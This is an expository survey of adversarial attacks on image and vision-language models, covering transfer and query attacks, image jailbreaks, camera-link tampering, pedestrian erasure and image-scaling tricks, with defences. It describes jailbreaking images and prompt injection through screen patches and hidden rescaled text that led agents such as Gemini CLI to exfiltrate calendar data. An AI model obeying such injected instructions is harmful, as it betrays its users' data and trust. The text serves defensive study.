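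Between less similar models, the usual problem is that the attack overfits, exploiting quirks of the substitute that the target does not share. Attackers can average the loss over several substitutes, or randomly crop and resize the image before each step so that only changes that work across these variations build up. They can also use momentum, which carries part of the previous steps' direction into the next one. *RobustBlack* (2024), a comparison of black-box attacks, reports success rates on an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier of 9% for a universal perturbation, 58% for a momentum method, 71% for one that randomly resizes the image and 99.95% for one that blends other pictures into it.

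### Estimating the change from the model's answers

An attacker who can submit images to the target may not need a substitute model. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides these query attacks into those that use the model's scores and those that use only its final label.

With scores, the attacker can measure a slope by trying both sides of the current image:

slope along u ≈ [L(x + hu) − L(x − hu)] / 2h

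where u is a pattern of pixel changes and h is a small number. Doing this for one pixel value at a time would take 301,056 queries for a single gradient. Methods such as NES instead let u be a random pattern over the whole image, measure the slope along a few dozen such patterns, and add the patterns together in proportion to their slopes. With 50 patterns, the combined direction is only a crude estimate, but it still has about √50, or seven, times the effect of random noise. A hundred steps at two queries per pattern come to 10,000 queries.

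Square Attack changes a randomly placed square of the image by the full amount allowed and keeps the change only if the correct label's score falls relative to the others, so it doesn't need to estimate a gradient. A few hundred queries are often enough to fool an undefended classifier if the attacker will accept any wrong label.

If the model returns only a label, small changes to the original image usually reveal nothing, because the label stays the same. Attackers therefore start from an image that already gets the wrong label, such as a photograph of something else, and move it towards the original. HopSkipJump does this in repeated rounds:

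1. It searches the straight line between the two images for the point where the label changes. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate the point to within a thousandth of the distance.
2. It submits slightly altered copies of the image at that point and records which of them still get the wrong label. Their average direction shows which way the boundary between the labels faces.
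3. It steps in that direction, further into the region of the wrong label, and searches the line to the original again, usually ending up closer than before.

Fifty rounds with a hundred copies each would take around 5,500 queries. An attacker who sees only the model's labels learns little from each query, so an attack typically takes thousands to tens of thousands of queries per photograph, and more if the attacker wants a particular wrong label.

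Whether a query attack is practical depends on the system. Ten thousand calls to a cheap online service may cost little. The clinic would have to file ten thousand claims with nearly identical retinal images, which an operator who monitors queries would easily spot. A device on a camera cable usually has no access to the model's output, so it can't run a query attack.

### One pattern for every frame

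A universal perturbation solves a different problem, which is the lack of time. The attacker looks for a single pattern δ that raises the loss on average over N sample images:

maximise (1/N) Σᵢ L(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ), with no value of δ larger than ε

The steps are the same as before, except that each uses new sample images and updates the same δ.

A linear model has the same gradient for every image, so a pattern that lowers the "someone waiting" score in one frame lowers it by the same amount in all of them. A real network's gradient changes from image to image, but if the gradients share a component, averaging them over many images preserves it, while the parts specific to single images tend to cancel. The size of the shared component has to be measured.

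Van Lier and colleagues tested whether a pattern computed from some footage also works on other footage. They trained a YOLOv3 detector on video of nine kinds of vehicle, mostly military, driving in circles at distances of 1,000 to 4,500 metres, then computed patterns that changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255. A pattern computed only from daytime infrared footage at 1,500 metres cut detection quality at the other distances by an average of 89%. Another, computed from two vehicle types, cut it by 97% on the seven others. Random noise with the same limit cut it by less than 1%, and the pattern with its values shuffled cut it by only 16%, so most of the effect comes from how the values are arranged.

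The patterns were much less effective on footage from the other type of camera or the other time of day, where they reduced detection quality by 2% to 42%. Each combination of camera and time of day had its own trained detector, so the test doesn't show whether the patterns weakened because the images changed or because the detector's weights did. Either way, an attacker needs footage and a model that match the target camera system fairly closely.

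Chow and colleagues measured how much time a universal pattern saves. Computing one for a smaller version of YOLOv3 took 8 hours, but applying it to an image took 0.00136 seconds. Their vanishing attack took 0.37 seconds per image because it optimised the perturbation for each image separately. A camera running at 30 frames a second would capture eleven new frames in that time. A faster chip would narrow the gap, but any device an attacker hides on a camera cable is likely to be slower than the graphics card in this experiment.

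The fixed pattern was also weaker. It cut the smaller YOLOv3's score from 72.5 to 20.4, compared with 0.6 for the per-image attack, and that of SSD512, a different detector, from 79.8 to 46.2. The remaining detections matter in live video, because a detector that misses an object in one frame may find it in the next. Van Lier and colleagues point out that an attack that makes everything vanish may also make an operator suspicious, because the system suddenly stops detecting anything.

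Chow and colleagues call the universal attack black-box because it needs no access to the model while it runs, but they used the victim model's gradients to compute the pattern beforehand. Keeping the weights secret therefore matters before the pattern is computed, and cutting off access to the model afterwards does not stop the attack.

### Models that answer in words

A vision-language model takes an image and text and writes a reply. In the common design, a network called a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a small connecting network converts these into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model continues the text. The output is open-ended, so attackers can aim for more than a wrong label. They might want the model to describe a different picture, write something it would normally refuse to write (a jailbreak), or carry out an action.

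An attacker can use an image to influence such a model through pixel noise or through text. Pixel noise, which the attacker computes with the methods above, depends on details of how the network processes numbers. Text, like the instruction in a doctored screenshot, requires no gradients or substitute model, and the attacker can write it with any image editor. Some attackers hide the text from people by making it tiny or nearly the same colour as the background, or by arranging the pixels so that it appears only after the software shrinks the image. Better reading ability does not protect a model from such text, since the model has to read the text to be misled by it.

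Mia and Amini (2025), in *JaiLIP*, used pixel noise for a jailbreak, with full access to the model. They adjusted an image to minimise

mean squared pixel change + c · (loss on a set of harmful sentences)

where c sets how much visible damage they would accept for a stronger effect. The sentences were 66 insults, and the model received no text while they optimised the image. They then paired the finished image with prompts from a standard test of toxic language. The share of replies that an automatic rater flagged rose from 33.7% to 69.2% for BLIP-2 and from 28.0% to 66.4% for MiniGPT-4, two older open models.

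Ordinary projected gradient descent, limited to changing each pixel value by at most 16 levels, had already achieved much of the new method's effect, reaching 62.8% on BLIP-2 but only 48.5% on MiniGPT-4. Mia and Amini call their changes imperceptible, but the JaiLIP image was further from the original than the 16-level image on both measures of visual similarity they report. On one of these measures, where 1 means identical, the JaiLIP image scored 0.47 and the 16-level image scored 0.60.

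The study got wider attention in June 2026 through an article from the researchers' own university, Florida International University. *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026) compares an altered picture of a panda to a skeleton key for a company's AI agent. A company that runs one of these open models has reason to worry, since anyone can download the same weights. The experiments do not cover attacks on a model whose weights the attacker lacks, and the tested models' safeguards may already have been weak, since they gave flagged replies a third of the time before any attack. In one example printed in the paper, the question was about driving through stop signs without being caught on camera. BLIP-2 repeated the question instead of refusing when given the clean image, but with the altered image it wrote a numbered list of advice that included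 coming to a complete stop.

### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tried to make such images work on other models. They attacked and tested more than 40 open models, optimising each image to draw harmful and useful answers to many different requests. Every image worked within 500 gradient steps on the model it was computed for, but almost none worked on any other model, even when the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model.

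Using more substitute models, the standard remedy, didn't help. Images computed against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group. The attack transferred only between very similar models. When two models had started from identical weights and differed in some of their training data, an image made for one raised the rated harmfulness of the other's answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made for. Images computed against eight such models together had almost full success against a ninth, but not against one that had gone through a different sequence of training stages. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that a serious effort mostly failed to find transferable image jailbreaks, not that they are impossible.

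Gupta and colleagues, who include Schaeffer, explain the failures with their distinction between pixels and internal values. In a model of this design, the language model receives the encoder's output instead of pixels. A connecting network that each developer trains separately converts this output, so an image jailbreak acts on the language model much as a perturbation of its internal values would. Text is the input that all these models share. Consistent with this, nonsense strings of text that Gupta and colleagues optimised on two of the models jailbroke some of the others up to 100% of the time, though with some models they never worked. Image attacks transferred only where the models represented images in closely aligned ways.

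### Transfer to commercial models

Less than a year after Schaeffer and colleagues reported their failures, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fooled commercial models with altered images most of the time. Their paper, *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, introduced M-Attack, in which the attacker picks a source image, such as a dog, and a target image, such as a market, and alters the source until a model describes it as the target.

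The substitutes were three versions of CLIP, a freely available network that learned to match images with captions. CLIP converts an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar images get similar embeddings. At each of 300 steps, M-Attack cuts a random crop covering at least half of the source image, enlarges it, and changes the pixels so that the crop's embedding moves closer to that of the target image or a crop of it. No pixel value may change by more than 16 levels.

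Cropping was essential. Matching the whole source image to the whole target produced the closest match on the substitute models but the worst results on the commercial models, because the attack overfitted to the substitutes. Cropping forces the attack to put recognisable features of the target into many parts of the picture. Using one substitute instead of three also reduced success by about 40%.

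Li, Zhao and colleagues measured success by having the commercial model describe both the altered image and the target, then having a language model rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Later papers use versions of the same test. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces one successor, M-Attack-V2, and *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) introduces another, IAU-FOA. In all the results below, the attacks could change pixel values by up to 16 levels.

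| Attack | Commercial model | Similarity that counts as success | Success rate | Measured by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M-Attack | GPT-4o | above 0.3 | 95% | Li and colleagues |
| M-Attack | Gemini 2.0 | above 0.3 | 78% | Li and colleagues |
| M-Attack | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 0.3 | 29% | Li and colleagues |
| M-Attack | GPT-6 Astra | above 0.3 | 40% | Zhao and colleagues |
| M-Attack-V2 | GPT-6 Astra | above 0.3 | 60% | Zhao and colleagues |
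| M-Attack | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | above 0.3 | 85% | Zhao and colleagues |
| M-Attack-V2 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | above 0.3 | 97% | Zhao and colleagues |
| M-Attack | Average of six models | 0.5 or more | 34.8% | Jia and colleagues |
| IAU-FOA | Average of the same six | 0.5 or more | 75.0% | Jia and colleagues |

M-Attack-V2 fixes a weakness in the cropping. Zhao and colleagues found that two heavily overlapping crops gave gradients at almost right angles, so successive steps barely reinforced one another. Most current vision encoders divide images into a fixed grid of blocks, and shifting a crop slightly changes the contents of every block. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradient over ten crops per step, which keeps the part they have in common. IAU-FOA also matches parts of the two images and varies brightness and colour balance during the computation. Its six targets included GPT-5.5 and Claude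 Opus 4.8, and in August 2026 it averaged 66.7% on five newer models.

Newer models are not reliably harder to fool. M-Attack did far better on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although different judge models scored the two tests. Extra reasoning has not helped much either. OpenAI's o3, which can reason about what is in a picture, sometimes mentioned suspicious artefacts in images from M-Attack-V2, but the attack still succeeded 98% of the time. Nie and colleagues found that more reasoning effort gave no reliable protection from their method, O-Attack. Using the same three kinds of CLIP substitute, O-Attack had an average success rate of 77.1% on ten commercial models, compared with 36.2% for M-Attack.

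The headline rates depend heavily on three choices in the experiments:

- **Similarity.** A score of 0.3 or 0.5 can mean that the description has the right main subject and little else. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also reports results for a threshold of 0.9, and there its attack succeeded only 3% to 15% of the time. In the original M-Attack experiments, GPT-4o's description contained every keyword for the target image in 13% of cases.
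- **Size of the change.** With a limit of 4 levels instead of 16, M-Attack's success on GPT-4o fell from 95% to 26%, and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 29% to 1%. On GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, every transfer attack that Zhao and colleagues tried was weak at 4 levels. A change of 16 levels can be visible as texture to someone looking for it.
- **Sample.** Jia and colleagues ran three attacks on both 100 and 1,000 pairs of images, and all three did about ten percentage points better on the smaller set. Many published results, including those for M-Attack-V2, come mainly from 100 pairs.

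Even so, a method that succeeds half the time is useful to an attacker who can prepare several images, and for some purposes a rough match is enough. Nie and colleagues used O-Attack to get unsafe images past content moderation, where the attacker only needs the model to mistake the image for something harmless.

These successes don't contradict the failures that Schaeffer and colleagues reported, because the attacks had different goals. To change how a model describes an image, the attacker has to change how the vision encoder represents it, and encoders trained on similar pictures and captions represent images in similar ways. A jailbreak also has to make the language model give a reply it would otherwise avoid, which depends on how that particular model responds to unusual values from the encoder. This explanation fits both sets of results, but nobody has tested it by pursuing both goals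 with the same substitute and target models. A defender can reasonably expect that an attacker without the weights can change how a closed model describes a picture. On present evidence, it is much harder for that attacker to produce faint noise that makes the same model drop its refusals.

### Agents that act on what is on the screen

When an agent operates a computer from screenshots, a misleading image can cause an action before any person has read the model's output.

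*MIP against Agent* (2025) describes "malicious image patches", regions of a screen whose pixels the attacker has optimised. When a patch appears in an agent's screenshot, the agent issues commands that the user never asked for, such as sending private data to the attacker. The patches worked across different user requests and screen layouts, so the attacker doesn't have to know what the user is doing. They are pixel noise and contain no instruction that a person could read.

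The software around a model may fail to parse or run a harmful command that the model outputs, so Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, tested the whole chain from screenshot to executed command. They placed patches on web pages they controlled and on a local copy of a Chinese developer site, and ran agents built on five open or publicly available models. In some of the successful attacks, the agent first ran the malicious command in a terminal and then went back to finish the user's task, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would have noticed nothing.

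M-Attack still succeeds if the model describes a market scene loosely, as "a busy street with stalls", but an agent's command may do nothing if one character is wrong. Transferring an attack to an unfamiliar agent is therefore probably harder than the results for image descriptions suggest, and closer to the jailbreak problem.

In both studies the patch appears on the screen itself, so these are scene attacks. Displaying a patch is easier than altering the screenshot file, since the attacker only has to get a picture onto a page that the agent will visit. Checking that the screenshot is authentic would not stop the attack, because the screenshot accurately records the page.

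## Where images have been altered between the camera and the model

An attacker who has computed a perturbation still has to get it into the data path. Researchers have tried inserting perturbations at several points, from the wires behind the image sensor to the web service that receives an upload. Some teams built the hardware but reported few measurements from it, while others measured carefully on recorded video but assumed the attacker had already broken in.

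### On the camera cable

In *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022) put a small computer between a USB camera and the machine that runs the detector. The small computer reads each frame, adds a stored pattern and passes the result on. It appears to the detector's machine as an ordinary camera. The attacker needs access to the cable but not to the operating system.

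The attacker also needs the detector's weights, because Wu and colleagues compute their patterns from its gradients. They tried two versions against a YOLO detector. The first adapts to each frame. To save time, it starts from the previous frame's perturbation and takes only one more gradient step, which works because neighbouring frames look alike. It ran at 12.44 frames a second, fast enough for driving video at 10 frames a second. The vanishing attack by Chow and colleagues, which starts afresh and takes ten steps for every image, ran at fewer than three on their hardware. But Wu and colleagues measured their speed on a desktop graphics card, which would be hard to hide on a camera cable because of its size and power consumption.

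The second version, a universal perturbation, suits a small device much better. Wu and colleagues designed it to make the detector report objects that weren't there. They computed it on one of seven maps from CARLA, a driving simulator, changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels, then tested it on 30 seconds of simulated driving from each map. The detector reported an average of 346 objects per frame on the original map. On the other six, which varied in roads, weather and time of day, the averages ranged from 25 to 100. Patterns they computed with Chow and colleagues' method produced at most about three objects per frame. Wu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to shrinking the step size as the computation goes on.

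The detector may still report some of the real objects among the false ones. On the map with the lowest count, about 11% of the boxes, or roughly three out of 25, matched boxes the detector had drawn on the unaltered frames. A detector that suddenly reports hundreds of objects is also easy to notice. The same method can remove boxes if the attacker lowers the loss instead of raising it, but these counts include only added boxes.

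All of these numbers come from software. Wu and colleagues demonstrate the device and have published its code, but they report no success rate, delay or frame rate for it. They also mention that a manufacturer could build the pattern into the camera, which would require no access to the cable.

Cars and phones mostly use a different link, the CSI-2 connection between the sensor and its processor. Ideguchi (2025), in a presentation on threats to vehicle image sensors, describes an attacker who gets into the vehicle and fits a device to this line to tamper with the images the car's computer receives. Liu, He and colleagues (2023), in *A practical man-in-the-middle attack on deep learning edge device*, attacked a camera link of this kind with a reprogrammable chip that adds thin strips of light to the picture. According to Wu and colleagues, the chip could only add strips of a single colour,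 while their own device can add any pattern. However, Liu and colleagues searched for effective strips without using the model's gradients, so their attacker doesn't need the model's weights. Their target was an image classifier rather than a detector, so it is hard to compare the strength of the two attacks.

Oyama, Yoshida and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Examples Created by Fault Injection Attack on Image Sensor Interface*, superimposed an electrical signal on the line carrying the image from the sensor, which turned chosen parts of the picture into noise. The sensor had already digitised the image correctly, so this counts as an input-only attack, even though the method resembles a sensor-signal attack. They calculated in advance which parts to corrupt for a particular traffic sign that the car would pass. In simulation, corrupting 5.2% to 5.5% of the image was enough to produce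 the wrong label they wanted. The attack also worked in hardware, on a sign classifier running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. With a pattern designed for varying views, it still worked when the sign appeared slightly larger, smaller or off to one side.

In earlier work, the same team used a single corrupted area to trigger a backdoor, a hidden reaction planted in the model during training. That attack worked 83% of the time, but it fails the second test for an input-only attack because it required a tampered model. The 2024 version works without a backdoor.

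Kühr and colleagues found only one attack on the camera link among 42 security papers, and they gave it the lowest of five risk levels. Their method multiplies a score for impact (3 out of 4 here) by one for feasibility (1 out of 4) and rescales the product. The attack scored low on feasibility because it required several pieces of purpose-built equipment, a group of experts and access within ten centimetres. Some attacks that shine light at the scene from ten metres away or more got the highest risk level.

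The point about equipment may be out of date, since shops sell adapters that can feed video into a CSI-2 input. But even a feasibility score of 2 would raise the risk level only to 2, and an attacker would still have to reach the cable.

### Software on the vehicle's computer

An attacker with access to the vehicle's software doesn't need the cable. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) gave themselves this access on small robot cars that follow a road at 1 to 2 metres per second. A network takes the lower half of each camera frame as input and predicts the point that the car should steer towards. They ran each attack ten times, and each run had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack.

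When the car's own computer ran projected gradient descent on every third frame, its processing time per frame rose by 3,360% and the frame rate fell by 68.5%. This also slowed the car's reactions, and monitoring the frame rate would have revealed the attack. An attacker with this hardware would do better to compute one pattern elsewhere and store it.

The effect on steering is harder to interpret because most of the change to the image must have been plain noise. The attack started from random noise of up to 1 unit on the network's rescaled input, about 57 of 255 brightness levels. It then took ten steps of 0.01, which together can move a pixel value by no more than a tenth of the noise limit. The attack shifted the steering value by 0.42 on average. A scene attack, which used a projector to throw false lane lines onto the track, shifted it by 0.27.

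Overwriting the model's output shifted the steering by 0.72 and added only 2.1% to the processing time. This supports the security engineer's objection that someone who already controls the machine has little reason to alter the image.

### Erasing people from a roadside camera

*Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (Hasan, Salek and colleagues, 2026) studies a system much like the one at the pedestrian crossing. A fixed camera watches an intersection in Clemson, South Carolina, and a roadside computer detects people in its images so it can warn approaching cars. Hasan, Salek and colleagues assume that the attacker has broken into that computer or the video stream.

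This attack erases pedestrians from the image without adding computed noise. A detector finds each pedestrian, and the program searches earlier frames for the most recent one in which the same rectangle was empty. It then copies the background from that frame over the person and blends the edges. The method could also erase vehicles, but Hasan and colleagues tested it only on pedestrians.

| Detector | Frame size | Reduction in detections | Frames in which every pedestrian vanished |
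| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO26 | 1280 × 720 | 97.59% | 94.48% |
| YOLO26 | 1920 × 1080 | 91.21% | 88.96% |
| Faster R-CNN | both sizes | about 87% | 70.55% to 74.69% |

The larger frames gave worse results partly because YOLO26 found more people in them, and the program had no earlier view of the empty background behind some of those people. Faster R-CNN often mistook background for pedestrians. When the attack replaced these areas with more background, the detector made the same mistake again. The lower score for Faster R-CNN therefore partly reflects these errors rather than real people it still detected after the attack.

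The success rates leave out frames for which no clean background was available, so a live attack would probably do somewhat worse. Hasan and colleagues used 191 frames, taken two seconds apart from recorded daytime video, and assumed the attacker had already broken in. The attack took 0.074 to 0.172 seconds per frame on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. They compare this with a 0.1-second limit for safety messages between vehicles and roadside equipment, which only the faster settings met. Even the fastest setting handles only about 13 frames a second, so it could not alter every frame of a video running at 30 frames a second.

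This attack completely changes a small area of the image, whereas most methods for making models robust assume a small limit on the change to each pixel or to the image as a whole. In the YOLO26 tests, the typical change (root mean squared error) was about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255 over a whole frame and about 42 inside the replaced rectangles.

With the pedestrian erased from the image, even a detector perfectly robust to noise would report an empty road, just as it would if the attacker had replaced the whole frame. A filter would find no adversarial pattern to remove, and a person watching the screen would probably miss the pedestrian too. The attacker also doesn't need to know the target's weights, because any reasonably fast detector can find the people to erase. A defence has to establish that the image isn't the one the camera took, or get its information about the road from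 another source.

Hasan and colleagues tested three existing programs for spotting edited images, and all three did about as well as guessing. They suggest that a program trained on this kind of edit might do better.

The method needs a stationary camera and a recent view of the background, so it can't erase someone who has stood in the same place since the recording began. A camera on a moving car rarely has an earlier picture that matches its current view.

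### CT scans in a hospital network

In 2019, Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel altered medical scans in a similar way. Their program, CT-GAN, cut a small block out of a three-dimensional lung scan, used a neural network to fill it with either a tumour or healthy tissue, and pasted it back. Three radiologists who didn't know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with an added tumour and declared the patient healthy in 94% of those with a tumour removed. After the team told them about the attack, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with an added tumour and 87% of those with one removed in a second set. The altered scans also fooled a lung-cancer screening model.

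The team also tested the break-in. With a hospital's permission, they connected a small computer to the network near a CT scanner. They could intercept and alter scans because these crossed the internal network unencrypted.

Unlike the clinic in the billing fraud, which alters the image before sending it, the hospital here is the victim. Encrypting and authenticating its internal traffic would stop a device on the network from altering images. DICOM, the usual standard for medical images, supports both, but a hospital has to switch them on, and its older machines have to be able to use them. Forging the images has probably become easier since 2019 because image generators have improved so much, but an attacker still has to get into the network.

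### Photographs on their way to a website

*Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks* (Moon, An and Song, 2022) considers an attacker who intercepts photographs that people upload to a service such as a social network, and perturbs them so that the service's automatic tags are wrong or insulting. The paper assumes the interception and does not demonstrate it. Most uploads now travel over encrypted connections, so an attacker would usually need control of the user's device or of a server that decrypts the traffic.

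Their defence uses the fact that an honest user has the photograph first. Before uploading it, the user's software makes a small change that moves the image further from any wrong label. If x is the original, r the strengthened version and a the attacker's version, the software looks for the r that solves

minimise over r: the largest value of L(a, c(x)) that the attacker can reach

where c(x) is the label that the model gives the original. No pixel value of r may differ from x by more than δ, and no pixel value of a may differ from r by more than ε. The software alternates between two steps. It attacks the current r with projected gradient descent, then adjusts r so that the attack does less damage.

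Moon and colleagues tested this on networks that they had already trained to resist attacks, with δ equal to ε. Changing the images raised accuracy under attack from 51.68% to 81.70% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories, with a limit of 8 levels. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4 levels, accuracy rose from 27.52% to 47.14%. Nearly all the benefit came from changing the images, since adding a training method designed for strengthened images raised accuracy only to 82.88% on CIFAR-10 and 48.24% on ImageNet.

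These figures assume that the attacker doesn't know about the strengthening. Moon and colleagues also tested an attacker who does know, and who tries to reconstruct the original image and attack that instead. Under the per-pixel limit, this attacker caused no extra errors, but much of that result is due to the scoring rule. An attack counted only if the result stayed within ε of the original, which the attacker never saw, and a real attacker would have no reason to stay within that distance. Under a limit on the total change, where the rule is easier to satisfy, the informed attacker had some success. Accuracy was 80.79% on CIFAR-10 and 47.54% on ImageNet, compared with 71.21% and 27.58% for unstrengthened images.

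The method has three further drawbacks. The software needs the gradients of the service's model, which a company may not want to give to every user. It also protects whatever label the model gives the original photograph, so if that label is wrong, strengthening makes it harder to change. And it doesn't stop a dishonest user, who would just not use it.

### Fabricated video in identity checks

Criminals have replaced camera images to get past remote identity checks. A customer opening a bank account online, for example, may have to show an identity document and then their face to a phone or laptop camera. Holding up a photograph or wearing a mask would be a scene attack. Criminals can instead use a software camera, a program that looks like a camera to other programs but sends the service a recording or a live face swap in place of video from the real camera.

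Some checks ask the customer to blink or turn their head. This defeats a printed photograph, but a live face swap can follow the same instructions. Encrypting the connection doesn't help either, because the fraudster owns the device at one end. Injected video therefore needs separate tests, and a European technical specification now describes some.

The clearest documented case comes from Shanghai. According to reports of the prosecution in 2021, two people bought photographs and personal data, turned the photographs into videos of moving faces, and used modified phones to feed these to a tax system's face check in place of the camera's video. They then issued false tax invoices worth about 500 million yuan (about 76 million dollars).

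In November 2024, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, warned banks about deepfakes in identity checks. Its list of warning signs included a customer using a third-party webcam plug-in during a live check. Much less is known about how often such attempts succeed. Many published growth rates come from companies that sell identity checks and count only the attacks their own products caught, which leaves out the attacks that succeeded.

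Checking the customer's device for suspicious software will not catch every attack. A fraudster could connect one of the video adapters that *Signing Right Away* describes to the phone's camera input, which leaves no software camera to find.

### Experiments and real incidents

The Shanghai fraud was a real crime, and Mirsky's team broke into a working hospital network with permission. The attacks on camera links, robot cars, roadside video and uploads are all research demonstrations, and several did not involve a live system. There seems to be no confirmed public case of someone adding computed noise to a live camera stream to fool a model, or of a criminal altering a patient's scan in transit.

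Part of the reason may be that such an attack would be hard to recognise afterwards. Many systems don't keep the frames they process, and a car with a hidden device on its camera cable would appear to have missed a pedestrian. But the fraudsters in Shanghai, who could send the face check any pixels they liked, chose to replace the whole picture. That required stolen photographs and a modified phone, but no knowledge of the model's gradients.

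## Attacks that exploit image decoding and resizing

The fraudsters in Shanghai sent the face check a fake video, and a person watching it would have seen the same fake. An attacker can also make the model receive a different image from the one a person sees. This works because the program that displays a photograph and the program that prepares it for a model often process the file differently. Resizing causes the largest differences between the two images.

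### Hiding a picture in the pixels that survive

Suppose a phone takes a photograph of 4000 × 3000 pixels and the model requires 224 × 224. The simplest resizing method, nearest-neighbour, copies one source pixel for each pixel of the small image and ignores the rest. It uses roughly every 18th column and every 13th row, or 50,176 of the 12 million pixels. An attacker who changes only those pixels, about 0.4% of the photograph, controls the whole small image. At full size, the changes appear as isolated dots.

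Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, introduced this image-scaling attack. They caused obvious errors in image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, even though the services did not disclose how they resized pictures. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, explain the general version, which also works on methods that blend several pixels:

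1. The attacker finds out the resizing method and the size of the small image.
2. They choose a harmless source picture S and a target picture T that the model should receive.
3. They solve for the smallest change Δ that makes the source shrink to the target:

minimise ‖Δ‖² such that every value of scale(S + Δ) is within ε of T

This is much easier than attacking a neural network, because resizing only computes weighted sums. Common libraries shrink an image first horizontally and then vertically, which amounts to multiplying it by two fixed matrices. The attacker can work backwards through the two steps, one column or row at a time, and needs no gradient, training data or knowledge of the model. They need to save the result in a lossless format such as PNG, since JPEG compression would blur the isolated dots.

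The model then labels the downscaled image correctly, so a more robust model would not help. The same is true of the attack that erased pedestrians from roadside video.

### Why averaging closes the gap

In this example, each pixel in the small image stands for a block of about 239 source pixels. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three popular libraries to see how many of those source pixels each resizing method uses. The last column below shows how much brighter the photograph becomes on average, out of 255 levels, if the attacker changes the small image from black to white.

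| Method | Source pixels read per small pixel | Share of the photograph read | Average brightening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 0.4% | 1 level |
| Bilinear (OpenCV, TensorFlow) | up to 4 | up to 1.7% | up to 4 levels |
| Bicubic (OpenCV, TensorFlow) | up to 16 | up to 6.7% | up to 17 levels |
| Area averaging | about 239 | 100% | 255 levels |

A small pixel is the sum w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …, where the s are source pixels and the weights w add up to 1. To shift it by t, the attacker needs a change with an L2 norm of at least

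t / √(w₁² + w₂² + …)

With nearest-neighbour, one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so the minimum is t. With area averaging, all 239 weights are equal and the minimum is t × √239, about 15.5t. Equal weights give the smallest sum of squares, so no other weighting of the same block gives a larger minimum.

The average change across the block also has to equal t. To make a block white in the small image, the attacker has to make it white on average in the large one, where a person can see it too.

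Tests by Quiring and colleagues support this. They used 600 source photographs and a standard classifier, and asked 36 people what they saw in the altered images. When OpenCV or TensorFlow shrank images by a factor of more than five in each direction, most people did not notice the hidden picture. Two attacks built to defeat area averaging still produced the attacker's chosen label every time, but the hidden picture was visible in every image. The gentler attack changed pixel values by roughly 95 of 255 levels.

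An engineer cannot tell from a resizing method's name whether it is safe. The Pillow library's bilinear and bicubic methods read a wider area the more they shrink an image, so they cover every source pixel, and people always spotted the hidden picture in attacks on them. Pillow's nearest-neighbour method is as vulnerable as the versions in other libraries.

Averaging leaves faint traces of the dots in the small image, and these sometimes cause a wrong label. Quiring and colleagues therefore also tried replacing each pixel the resizer reads with the median of its neighbours. This restored the original label for at least 99.6% of the attacked images. A faster version, which picks a neighbour at random, restored 88% to 98%.

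Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, found a weakness in the median filter. Swapping in a different picture requires large changes to the median, but an adversarial perturbation only has to move it slightly, so the attacker can alter fewer pixels. They combined the resizing trick with HopSkipJump, which uses only a model's labels, on photographs three times the model's width and height. With 10,000 queries and the same limit on the total change, adjusted for image size, the trick raised the success rate from 33% to 74%. The median filter reduced it to 39%, removing most of the advantage. The random filter withstood the attack because on average it turns any resizing method into plain averaging.

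On Tencent's commercial service, the combined attack succeeded on 51.7% of images and the ordinary attack on 21.8%. Each image took 3,000 queries, which cost $1.18.

### Text that appears only after shrinking

For years, the usual aim of these attacks was to make a model mislabel an image. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes using them to give an AI agent hidden instructions. The researchers chose pictures with large dark areas and brightened the pixels that most affect the result of bicubic resizing. When the software shrank the picture, the dark background turned red and black text appeared on it.

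In the main demonstration, a user gave such a picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, which could access the user's accounts through the automation service Zapier. The agent read the hidden text and emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The attack also worked on Gemini's website and programming interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an agent from another company. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture, so even a careful user would have seen nothing wrong.

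The researchers first had to identify each system's resizing method. They submitted images of checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges, and recognised the method from the distortions.

According to a market-news summary by AllMind AI, Google said that the problem was not a flaw in its default configuration and arose only if a user switched off safeguards. Trail of Bits had used the default settings for the Zapier connection, which approve every action without asking. Both accounts can be true if they refer to different defaults. But Google's answer concerns the agent's permissions, and asking for approval would not have revealed the hidden text.

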